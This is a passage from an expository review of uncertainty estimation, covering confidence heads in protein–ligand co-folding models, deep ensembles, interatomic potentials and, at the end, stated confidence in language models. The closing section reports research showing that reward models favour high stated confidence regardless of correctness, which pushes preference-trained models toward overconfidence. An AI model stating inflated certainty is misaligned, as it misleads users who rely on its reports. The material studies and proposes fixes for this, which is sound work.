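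Rathkopf, a philosopher of science, uses this case to defend confidence heads as a sound part of scientific inference. He argues that researchers should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, including the steps that catch errors, not just the part that generates structures. In his view, the head can detect errors that the generating part keeps making because the head is trained on a different objective. AlphaFold 3 also ranks its candidate structures partly by fixed rules, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

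This is a good answer to the claim that a model that invents structure can never support knowledge. How many errors the head catches still has to be measured, and the result for one kind of error may not hold for another. Rathkopf accepts, when discussing weather models, that past success supports future use only if the conditions are relevantly similar. Disorder is a favourable case because it leaves recognizable traces in a protein's amino-acid sequence, so a network can learn to detect it across unrelated proteins.

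### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

Drug discovery is a harder test. Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein, and chemists want to know a ligand's pose, meaning its position and shape in the protein's binding pocket. Co-folding models predict the structures of the protein and ligand together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) tested four of them, AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, on a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for all four.

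A complex released after the cutoff can still resemble the training data, so the team also measured how similar each one was to its nearest match there. They multiplied the overlap between the two ligand poses by the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins had in common. The resulting score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was above 50 for three quarters of the ligands, compared with 87% of complexes in PoseBusters, an older benchmark on which these models do well.

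The team counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms were within 2 Å of their true positions (as a root-mean-square average) and the distances between protein and ligand were also accurate. For all four models, accuracy rose clearly with similarity. The models predicted some unfamiliar complexes well, mainly because these contained ligands that occur in many training structures. Without complexes containing such ligands, the relation between similarity and accuracy was closer to a straight line.

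*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the benchmark with seven models and a simpler measure, the chemical similarity of the ligand alone. It also required predictions to be physically plausible. The models' top-ranked predictions were right 80.8% of the time for the tenth of complexes with the most familiar ligands, and 24.9% of the time for the tenth with the least familiar.

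The unfamiliar complexes are no harder physically. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the true shape of the protein, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity. The models also usually find the pocket, since at least 90% of each model's predictions reproduced its shape fairly well. Their typical error is to misplace a ligand that binds a familiar pocket in an unfamiliar pose. More training data of the same kind did not visibly help. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 with a training cutoff of June 2023, had more familiar complexes in the benchmark but was no better on the unfamiliar ones.

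### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Škrinjar and colleagues chose one ipTM threshold for each model and tested how well it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, using 250 of each at every level of similarity. Boltz-1's threshold classified 70–90% of them correctly, and the other models' thresholds classified less than 75% correctly. These rates did not depend on similarity, so the confidence heads distinguished correct from incorrect predictions about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones.

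That is a success, but it doesn't mean that a given ipTM is equally trustworthy at every level of similarity. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which removes the drop in accuracy. Suppose 75% of right predictions and 25% of wrong ones score above a threshold at every level. Where 80% of all predictions are right, 92% of those above the threshold are right. Where only 25% of all predictions are right, 50% of those above the threshold are right. The share of predictions above the threshold also falls, from 65% to 38%, but much less than overall accuracy does. A chemist who had checked the threshold on familiar complexes would be badly overconfident about new ones.

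The best thresholds also differed between models: 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. An ipTM of 0.9 is therefore above the threshold for Chai-1 but below it for Protenix. The team chose these thresholds on the benchmark itself, and reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public peer review, warn that the thresholds may not apply to other structures. The reviewers also point out that AlphaFold 3's developers used structures from part of the test period to choose between versions of their model, which could inflate its results.

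Boltz-1's advantage may come from the design of its confidence head. According to the PREreview reviewers, this head has its own full-sized network, so it may depend less on what the main network has computed. But Boltz-1's developers also changed the training, so the benchmark cannot show whether the design or the training explains the advantage.

Broster and colleagues measured how well ipTM separated right predictions from wrong ones without fixing a threshold. For the top-ranked prediction, its AUROC ranged from 0.612 to 0.839 across the seven models. The mean was 0.757, so a right prediction had a higher ipTM than a wrong one about three times in four. Among the 10% of predictions with the highest ipTM, 92.1% were right, compared with 27.3% of the 10% with the lowest.

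Confidence was much less useful for choosing among several poses of the same complex. Each model generated 25 poses, and the one with the highest ipTM was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. This comparison slightly understates how well ipTM ranks poses, because in about three quarters of cases the 25 poses were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. In the remaining cases, choosing by ipTM raised the success rate from 54.3% to 61.4%. Rathkopf cites a test by AlphaFold 3's developers in which ranking by confidence selected more accurate structures as the number of candidates grew. For ligand poses, Škrinjar and colleagues found no such benefit from using five random starts instead of one.

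### Agreement between repeated predictions

Broster and colleagues got better discrimination by ignoring the confidence head and checking how closely the 25 poses agreed. Their CORE score uses the distances $\delta_{i,1}$, $\delta_{i,2}$ and $\delta_{i,3}$ from each pose $i$ to the three poses most like it, and treats any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å:

$$\text{CORE} = 1 - \frac{1}{3 \times 25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{\min(\delta_{i,m},\, 2)}{2}.$$

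The CORE score is 1 if every pose has three exact copies and 0 if no pose has another within 2 Å. Its mean AUROC was 0.866. The top-ranked prediction was correct in 96.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of cases and 5.8% of the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaging CORE with ipTM lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.851.

The team designed the score after studying the benchmark they tested it on, which usually makes a result look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because the plain average distance between poses had an AUROC of 0.848. Agreement was also informative on unfamiliar complexes. Where similarity to the training data was below 50, the median distance between poses was 0.24 Å when all 25 were right and 1.78 Å when none were. But a model can produce the same wrong pose 25 times, and measuring agreement does not reveal that error.

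### New ligands for a familiar protein

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reached a more favourable conclusion. During a search for antiviral drugs, they had determined but not published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein. For the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the poses to within 2 Å, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for the docking program DOCK3.7. The confidence values separated right from wrong poses with AUROCs of 0.756 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT over the ligand's atoms, 0.746 for Chai-1's ipTM and 0.752 for Boltz-2's ipTM.

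Neither accuracy nor confidence depended strongly on how much a ligand resembled those in the training data. This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands' chemistry, and the protein was familiar. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoffs. Most of the new ligands also belonged to four chemical families and bound in the same pocket. Many of these complexes would probably count as familiar by a measure that includes the pose and the pocket. The Mac1 result is good evidence for using confidence values in the later stages of a drug project, when chemists vary known ligands of a well-studied protein. It is weaker evidence for using them on new targets.

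AlphaFold 3 did poorly at predicting changes in the protein's own shape. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop near the pocket had swung open, and the model predicted none of these openings. It still often placed the ligand correctly, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned patterns of interaction more than physics.

Deliberately altered binding sites provide stronger evidence of this. According to Kim and colleagues, Masters and colleagues (2025) introduced mutations that filled the binding sites of proteins, and co-folding models still produced high-confidence poses even though the interactions were physically impossible. This is partly because the head learns by comparing predictions with experimentally determined structures, and every protein–ligand complex among them actually formed. The head therefore sees no examples without a true pose, and training does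 not constrain its output for such inputs, as with Young's inputs of kind B.

### Confidence as a guide to binding and function

For the same reason, high confidence in a pose is weak evidence that a ligand binds at all. Kim and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 3's confidence on molecules that docking programs had selected as candidate ligands for three other proteins and that laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated true ligands from false candidates less well than docking scores or Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength did.

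Boltz-2 has separate outputs for binding strength and for confidence in the structure. On Mac1, its predictions of binding strength correlated with measured potency better than any other score in the study, but their AUROC for separating right poses from wrong ones was only 0.538. Its ipTM, a measure of confidence in the structure, had an AUROC of 0.752 on the same task.

*CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for drug resistance. pLDDT had a correlation of only 0.03 with measured changes in how strongly the drug fenebrutinib binds to mutants of the protein BTK. Even for structural errors, its correlation had a magnitude of only 0.42 in complexes where a small molecule holds two proteins together. The paper promotes a competing measure, so its choice of tests may not be neutral, but a near-zero correlation with binding strength is unsurprising because pLDDT was not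 trained to predict it.

Protein designers nevertheless often use confidence to decide which candidates to make. LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested this practice on variants of lanmodulin, a protein that binds rare-earth metals. For one group, they generated about 10,000 designs and kept 93, using pLDDT and other structural filters. Of the 90 that could be produced in sufficient quantity, only 15 (16.7%) bound the metal terbium. In a second group, designed with a model trained on binding measurements, 80 of 96 (83.3%) bound it. Yet the second group had a lower average structural confidence score from Boltz-2, 0.82 compared with 0.90.

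The gap between 16.7% and 83.3% overstates the harm of selecting on confidence, because the two groups came from different design methods and the binding model had trained on about 2,500 proteins, many of them lanmodulin variants. LoPrete and Jeremić acknowledge both limits. They also work for the company that built the binding model, and their data are not public.

Comparisons within each group are more informative because they hold the design method fixed. Boltz-2's confidence score separated binders from non-binders with an AUROC of 0.85 in the group designed for binding, but only 0.53 in the group selected on confidence. It scored 0.52 in a third group, which came from a model that generates sequence and structure together. Selection may explain part of the 0.53, since it had already removed most low-confidence designs. Boltz-2's estimate of the probability of binding was more consistent,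 with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.76 and 0.56 in the same three groups, although its developers trained that output on small molecules, not metal ions. The model trained on binding measurements did best in every group, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.92.

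## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, such as FGN's four networks, compares predictions from several separately trained networks. The 25 ligand poses whose agreement was informative all came from one co-folding model. Repeated samples from one language model also share the same trained weights, so an error in those weights can affect every sample. Separately trained networks are more likely to make different errors, but they can also make the same ones.

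### How an ensemble combines its members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which need a probability distribution over all of a network's weights. Their method uses a network that outputs a probability distribution, and trains it with a proper scoring rule as the penalty. The developer gives several copies of the network (five by default) different random starting weights and trains each copy on the whole training set, in a different random order. An optional step adds a second version of each training input, shifted by 1% of the input's range in the direction that raises the penalty. This makes the predictions change more smoothly between similar inputs.

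Many older ensembles trained each member on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. Random starting weights and shuffled training data made the members differ enough without it.

For a classifier, the ensemble's forecast is the average of the members' probabilities. For a numerical outcome, each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the forecast is an equal mixture of the $M$ bell curves. If $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

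$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

A deep ensemble's predictive variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. Researchers usually interpret the average variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five members predict means of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, each with a variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.0, and their variance is (0 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/5 = 0.02. The total variance is therefore 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a single member.

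Suppose the true value is 3.0 and the members predict 1.00, 1.02, 0.99, 1.01 and 0.98. The disagreement term is only 0.0002, so the total variance is 0.0402 and the standard deviation is still 0.20. The true value is ten standard deviations from the forecast, an error that can't be detected from the members' close agreement.

### What disagreement measures

A short identity explains how this can happen. For any outcome $y$,

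$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - y)^2 = (\mu_* - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error of the members, and the right side is the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the disagreement. Disagreement therefore equals the squared error that averaging removes. If the truth is 3.0, the five members with means from 0.8 to 1.2 have an average squared error of 4.02, and their mean has a squared error of 4.00. The disagreement is the difference of 0.02, and it puts no limit on the squared error of 4.00 that the members share.

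In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) derive the same relation for the Brier score. If two members give the right answer probabilities of 90% and 50%, their Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The ensemble's probability is 70%, and its penalty is 0.09. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, the ensemble never does worse than its members do on average. This guarantee applies to every input, so it holds under any distribution shift. But it is only relative to the ensemble's own members, and if they are all badly wrong, the ensemble can be too.

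No theorem gives the coverage of an ensemble's intervals. Kompa, Snoek and Beam measured it in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2021), using nine datasets with numerical outcomes and no deliberate distribution shift. They trained ensembles of 40 networks and took the range of the middle 95% of the members' predictions as a 95% interval. These intervals were too narrow, and their coverage was well below that of several other methods.

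However, the test omitted an important part of the method. The members were ordinary networks that output a single value, so the intervals reflected only their disagreement and ignored the noise in the outcomes. In the worked example above, this would mean using a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.06. If 0.06 is correct, a 95% interval based on 0.02 covers only about 74% of outcomes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had shown the same weakness with 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, where the spread of ordinary networks' predictions measured uncertainty less well than a variance the networks had learned to predict.

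### Why members diverge, and why they sometimes don't

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and different random starts lead to different settings. Near the training data, the training penalty keeps the networks' predictions close together. Further away, it has no effect, so the networks extrapolate differently. In the test with 20 points, combining several networks helped most far from those points.

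But nothing forces the members to differ. In an extreme case, each member is a straight line fitted by least squares to the same points. Every random start then leads to the same line, so the members agree everywhere, even if the true relation bends sharply just beyond the data. Neural networks vary more, but the members of a deep ensemble still share their training data, their architecture and the resulting biases. They all learn any systematic error in the training labels, and if the architecture produces flat predictions for extreme inputs, it does so in every member.

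### Tests on altered images

Early evidence favoured ensembles. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) applied several uncertainty methods to standard datasets, most of them image collections, and then rotated, shifted or corrupted the test images. According to Kompa and colleagues, who later reused the predictions, deep ensembles were the most robust to these changes.

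Kompa and colleagues turned each prediction into a set of labels by adding the most probable labels until their probabilities totaled 95%. They then measured coverage, which is how often the set contained the right label. When they shifted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection sideways, the ensemble's sets had coverage of at least 95% at every distance. One other method also achieved this, but its sets were larger.

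Corruptions such as blur and fog were harder. The CIFAR-10 test had 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity. Up to the third level, the ensembles reached 95% coverage in at least half of cases, but coverage fell at higher levels. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, ensembles gave the best coverage for the size of their sets at all five levels. Their sets grew as the images became more corrupted, but no method's sets grew enough to maintain 95% coverage.

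### The case for one larger network

An ensemble has several times as many weights as one of its members, so it might do better simply because it is bigger. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers with one wider network of the same family. The two had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 and on a newer collection of similar images. The images on which they improved on a single ResNet-18 also tended to be the same. Across many architectures, the relationship between performance on familiar images and performance on shifted images was the same for ensembles and single networks, as measured by accuracy, calibration error and both proper scores.

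Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members helps detect shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty reveals. They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities $p_k$ as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0 when one label has all the probability. By this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions. The variance was higher on shifted images, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, it differed between familiar and shifted images by at most a few percentage points.

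In these tests, disagreement between ensemble members added almost nothing to the warning that the members' own probabilities already gave. In principle, disagreement could reveal a shift that those probabilities don't show. For example, two members that are certain of different labels have an average uncertainty of 0 but a variance of 0.5.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need an ensemble to detect a shift. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a practical way to improve on a given network, since training several copies doesn't require a new design. Their shifted images showed the same kinds of object as the training images. A recent test on cancer drugs suggests that models that predict a number and a separate variance behave differently.

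### Drug response in cancer cells

*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (Iversen, Renard and Baum, 2026) compared seven methods for predicting how strongly a drug affects a line of laboratory-grown cancer cells. The methods predicted the logarithm of the drug concentration that has half the maximum effect. The main dataset, GDSC, contained 292,165 measurements of 367 drugs on 924 cell lines, and each test used cell lines that were not in the training data.

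The team ranked the predictions by uncertainty and measured how much the error fell when they kept only the most confident tenth. They also computed a ranking skill, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ordering of the errors. The table shows five of the methods. The quantile network predicts the median and both ends of a 90% interval, and Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network ten times, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

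| Model | Source of uncertainty | Mean squared error, all predictions | Mean squared error, most confident 10% | Ranking skill |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single Gaussian network | Predicted variance | 0.237 | 0.077 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble of ten Gaussian networks | Predicted variance and disagreement | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.52 |
| Quantile network | Width of predicted interval | 0.250 | 0.108 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | Disagreement between decision trees | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
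| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement between runs | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.21 |

On these familiar data, the ensemble of Gaussian networks was no better than a single one, and both were well calibrated. Methods that relied on disagreement alone ranked errors less well, probably because much of the error came from measurement noise, which disagreement does not reflect.

The results changed when the team added artificial offsets to the test data. As the offsets grew, the disagreement between the ten Gaussian networks rose early and kept rising. The uncertainty from single networks with a variance or interval output changed much less. The random forest's disagreement hardly changed until the offsets were large.

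Iversen and colleagues then trained the models on another drug screen, CTRPv2, and tested whether high uncertainty could identify cases from other sources. Every method except the single Gaussian network detected the largest shift, a change in the technology used to measure gene activity. All the methods flagged samples from leukaemia patients, which came from a different laboratory. Detection was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6, when the team used GDSC's drug responses with matching gene measurements, which left mostly biological differences.

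The team concludes that methods that output only a variance or an interval do not respond to shift. That is too broad for the real datasets, because the quantile network detected the change of technology. The result for the single Gaussian network still matters because that network was as accurate as the ensemble on GDSC. The ensemble's better reaction to shift is therefore hard to explain by accuracy, which is how Abe and colleagues explained it for image classifiers. For this kind of prediction, disagreement between the ensemble's members gave a warning of shift that the variance output did not. The ensemble of Gaussian networks also ranked errors on familiar data well, but it took about ten times as long to train.

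The random forest's intervals were too narrow on GDSC but well calibrated on CTRPv2, although the team computed them the same way on both. Good calibration on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that disagreement among an ensemble's members is the right size on another.

### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a model that computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. Researchers train it on quantum-mechanical calculations and use it to simulate materials that would take too much computation to model directly. Simulations can easily reach arrangements unlike any in the training data, so many researchers use ensembles to detect them.

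*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building an ensemble for carbon. One used different random starts and another used resampled training data. The other two took all their members from a single training run, one by saving the network at different times and the other by switching off random units. Each ensemble had 100 members, and the dataset had 4,788 arrangements of atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene.

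On held-out arrangements from the same data, the average spread and the average error were similar in size, although the resampled ensemble was overconfident about forces. The team then stretched and compressed the crystals and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. For graphite and graphene near their normal spacing, the quantum-mechanical energies fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. For diamond, most fell outside that range, whereas a calibrated bell curve would leave only about a third outside. The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, but their atomic surroundings hardly overlapped with those in the test.

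As the crystals got further from the training data, the spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensemble methods, and a potential with a more modern architecture showed similar overconfidence, with some levelling off.

One possible cause is the networks' tanh function, whose output flattens out for large inputs. In strongly compressed graphene, the last tanh outputs were all close to their limits, which could make the members agree. But the same was true at normal spacing, where the predictions were good, so Kurniawan and colleagues do not consider this a full explanation. Switching off more units widened the spread for diamond, but with 80% of them off the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. A user would also need to know the size of the error already to choose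 how many units to switch off.

Even when the spread follows the error, a poor threshold can stop an ensemble from detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of potentials for tungsten against a geometric criterion called D-optimality. This criterion represents each atom's surroundings as a list of numbers and selects training examples that span as large a volume as possible. It then writes each new example as a weighted combination of the selected ones and counts it as unfamiliar if any weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

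The team first trained the potentials on slightly deformed crystals, snapshots of moving atoms and simple defects, and tested them on more complex defects. The geometric criterion flagged over 99% of the test configurations, while an ensemble that compared predicted forces missed about 16%. In a harder test, the training data was 30 deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten, and every test configuration was unfamiliar by design. The ensemble flagged only 0.076% of them, while the geometric criterion flagged 75.4%.

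In this harder test, the ensemble's spread still correlated strongly with the actual errors, but the single threshold was too high and accepted almost every prediction. Shuang and colleagues set it at the upper quartile of the training errors plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. The potentials had very small errors on the deformed crystals and much larger ones on the spheres, which widened that distance. For example, if half the training errors are close to 0 and half are close to 0.1, the quartiles are about 0 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, well above even the larger errors.

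The comparison between 0.076% and 75.4% is therefore weak evidence about deep ensembles in general, particularly since the members were linear models and not neural networks. The test also contained no familiar cases, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a rule that flags every input would have scored 100%. The geometric criterion uses only the outer edge of the training data, so it can miss unfamiliar arrangements that lie in gaps between clusters. Shuang and colleagues propose applying it separately to each cluster.

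A much larger test found that disagreement can be a weak guide to error even without a deliberate shift. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four AIMNet2 potentials on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.229. They also defined a prediction as unreliable if its error was above 1.64 kilocalories per mole, and flagged the half of the molecules with the most disagreement as unreliable. This classified 57.6% of all the molecules correctly, less than the 60% from calling every prediction reliable.

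That baseline makes the ensemble look slightly worse than it was. The rule had to call half of the predictions unreliable although only 40% were, and a random choice of half would have been right 50% of the time. The disagreement contained some information, but Mehdi and colleagues' own method did much better and was right 71.6% of the time. Their method is essentially a confidence head they trained on the potential's past errors. The ensemble had no such training, so the comparison favours their method, but a user with access to past errors could train a confidence head too.

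### Detecting an unfamiliar input and estimating its error

An uncorrected ensemble can also overestimate its errors. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks to predict the spatial extent of the electrons in small molecules from QM9, a collection of about 130,000. The ensemble's uncertainties were too large, with a calibration error of 0.27, measured as the gap between the intended and actual coverage of its intervals. The team then corrected the uncertainties with isotonic regression, which can increase or decrease them but keeps their order. Fitting this correction on held-out molecules reduced the calibration error to 0.01.

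The correction measures how spread relates to error in the held-out molecules, and a shift can change that relation. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 0.1 and a typical error of 0.1 on familiar inputs, but a spread of 0.2 and a typical error of 2 on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.15 on the spread separates the two groups, but the spread underestimates the error on unfamiliar inputs by a factor of ten, which can't be detected from the familiar inputs.

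Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires the spread to be larger on them than on familiar inputs, and a threshold that separates the two. Estimating the error also requires knowing how spread relates to error under the new conditions. In the strongly compressed carbon crystals, the spread fell as the error rose, so no correction that kept the uncertainties in the same order could have made them accurate at both ends of the range. A user would need another measure, such as distance from the training data, or some correct answers from the new conditions.

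Active learning, which Zanisi and colleagues used for plasma simulations, can provide those answers because its users calculate the true values for the cases the model is least certain about. Garain and colleagues tried this with WS22, a collection of molecules in distorted shapes, and found that calibrated ensembles let them skip more than 20% of the quantum-mechanical calculations as redundant. Users could also refit the correction with the new calculations as the simulation reaches unfamiliar configurations, provided they keep some of those calculations out of training.

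## Stated confidence in language models and the effect of preference training

When a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the number's reliability depends on what training rewarded the model for writing. This is because the chatbot has no output head for its uncertainty, as a weather model does, and no disagreement between members, as a deep ensemble does.

### What next-word prediction calibrates

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and penalize the model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the penalty is

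$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

This is the logarithmic score added up over all tokens. It is strictly proper, so the model with the lowest expected penalty gives each token its actual probability of coming next in text of that kind. Those probabilities predict what people write, even when it is false. Suppose 60% of the texts that contain "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 40% with "Canberra". The ideal predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated to the text even though the capital is Canberra.

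A written percentage has the same problem. Suppose people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right 70% of the time. A model that predicted text perfectly would use the phrase where people would, and the training penalty would not push the 90 towards 70. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for training models on numerical records instead, says a language model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". But people hedge more about obscure facts than about familiar ones, and a model can learn that pattern from text. Its percentages could then rank answers well even if they were all too high.

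On multiple-choice exams, predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the right answer. In a text that includes the answer key, the letter after "Answer:" is usually correct, so the probability of that letter is close to the probability that it is right. This may explain the early finding that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) credits partly to Kadavath and colleagues (2022).

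Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because one meaning can have many wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assesses a patient. With one prompt, the model assigns probabilities of 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". With another prompt containing the same facts, it assigns 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total stays at 60%. That total is still a probability of wording, so Dixon fits a correction on separate cases to convert it into a probability that the patient's case is urgent, which might be 51%. In experiments with two models, probabilities derived from wording in this way were better than the percentages the models printed.

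### What preference training changes

After pretraining, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement about which is better. They use these to train a reward model $R$, which gives a score to any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

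The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. This is again a logarithmic score, here applied to a forecast of which answer the judge preferred. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model, often with an algorithm called PPO. From this point on, a token's probability only describes how often the model picks it, and no scoring rule ties it to frequencies in text or to the truth.

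Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, show how far these probabilities can be from the odds. They gave 12 language models short texts, such as one in which someone draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is 50.2%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. This is defensible in a sense, since red is the better guess and a model trained to give the best answer should nearly always choose it, but the 99.7% is then the probability of the reply rather than the chance of drawing red. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4o-mini often chose the color mentioned first, whatever the numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B chose the one mentioned second. In the open models, training to follow instructions made the probabilities too concentrated.

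Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, cite two early reports that models are overconfident after preference training, one by Kadavath and colleagues and the other by OpenAI on GPT-4 (2023). Stated confidence then seemed to offer a way to avoid this problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work from 2023 showing that the percentages these models write can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high if the prompt simply asks for a number. However, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and similar models stated too much confidence, and that no single prompting strategy worked across models and datasets.

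### Reward models prefer high confidence

Leng and colleagues asked whether preference training itself makes stated confidence too high. They had two published models, each in a version from before preference training and one from after, answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

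To find out why, the team tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They added a prompt that explains the confidence scale and appended a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without ratings.

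A small bias of this kind can have a large effect on what a model writes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate one small step of reward training by

$$\log\frac{\pi'(z_1)}{\pi'(z_2)} = \log\frac{\pi(z_1)}{\pi(z_2)} + \eta\,\bigl(r(z_1) - r(z_2)\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities of a response before and after the step, $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the same answer with "95%" and "70%" attached, and suppose the model is equally likely to write either. If the higher number earns slightly more reward, so that the last term is 0.1, then after 30 such steps the odds are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, in favor of "95%". Whether the answer is right doesn't enter into the calculation.

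However, ordinary preference training rarely includes explicit confidence ratings. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, calibration got worse under standard PPO even though none of the training prompts asked for a rating. The bias must then have worked indirectly, perhaps by rewarding assertive wording in ordinary answers, which the model later carried over to its ratings. According to Lovering and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that reward-based training made models more likely to write phrases like "I am certain" than "maybe", which fits this explanation.

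### Two repairs and what they reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which needs to know the correct answers. One, called PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with a high rating $h$ and a low rating $l$:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\bigr).$$

This penalizes the reward model unless it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating from the answer, computes the reward $\hat r$ without it, and adjusts the result by comparing it with a running average $\Delta$ of past rewards:

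$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, an answer worth 1.5 earns 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and only 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer worth 0.5 earns 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

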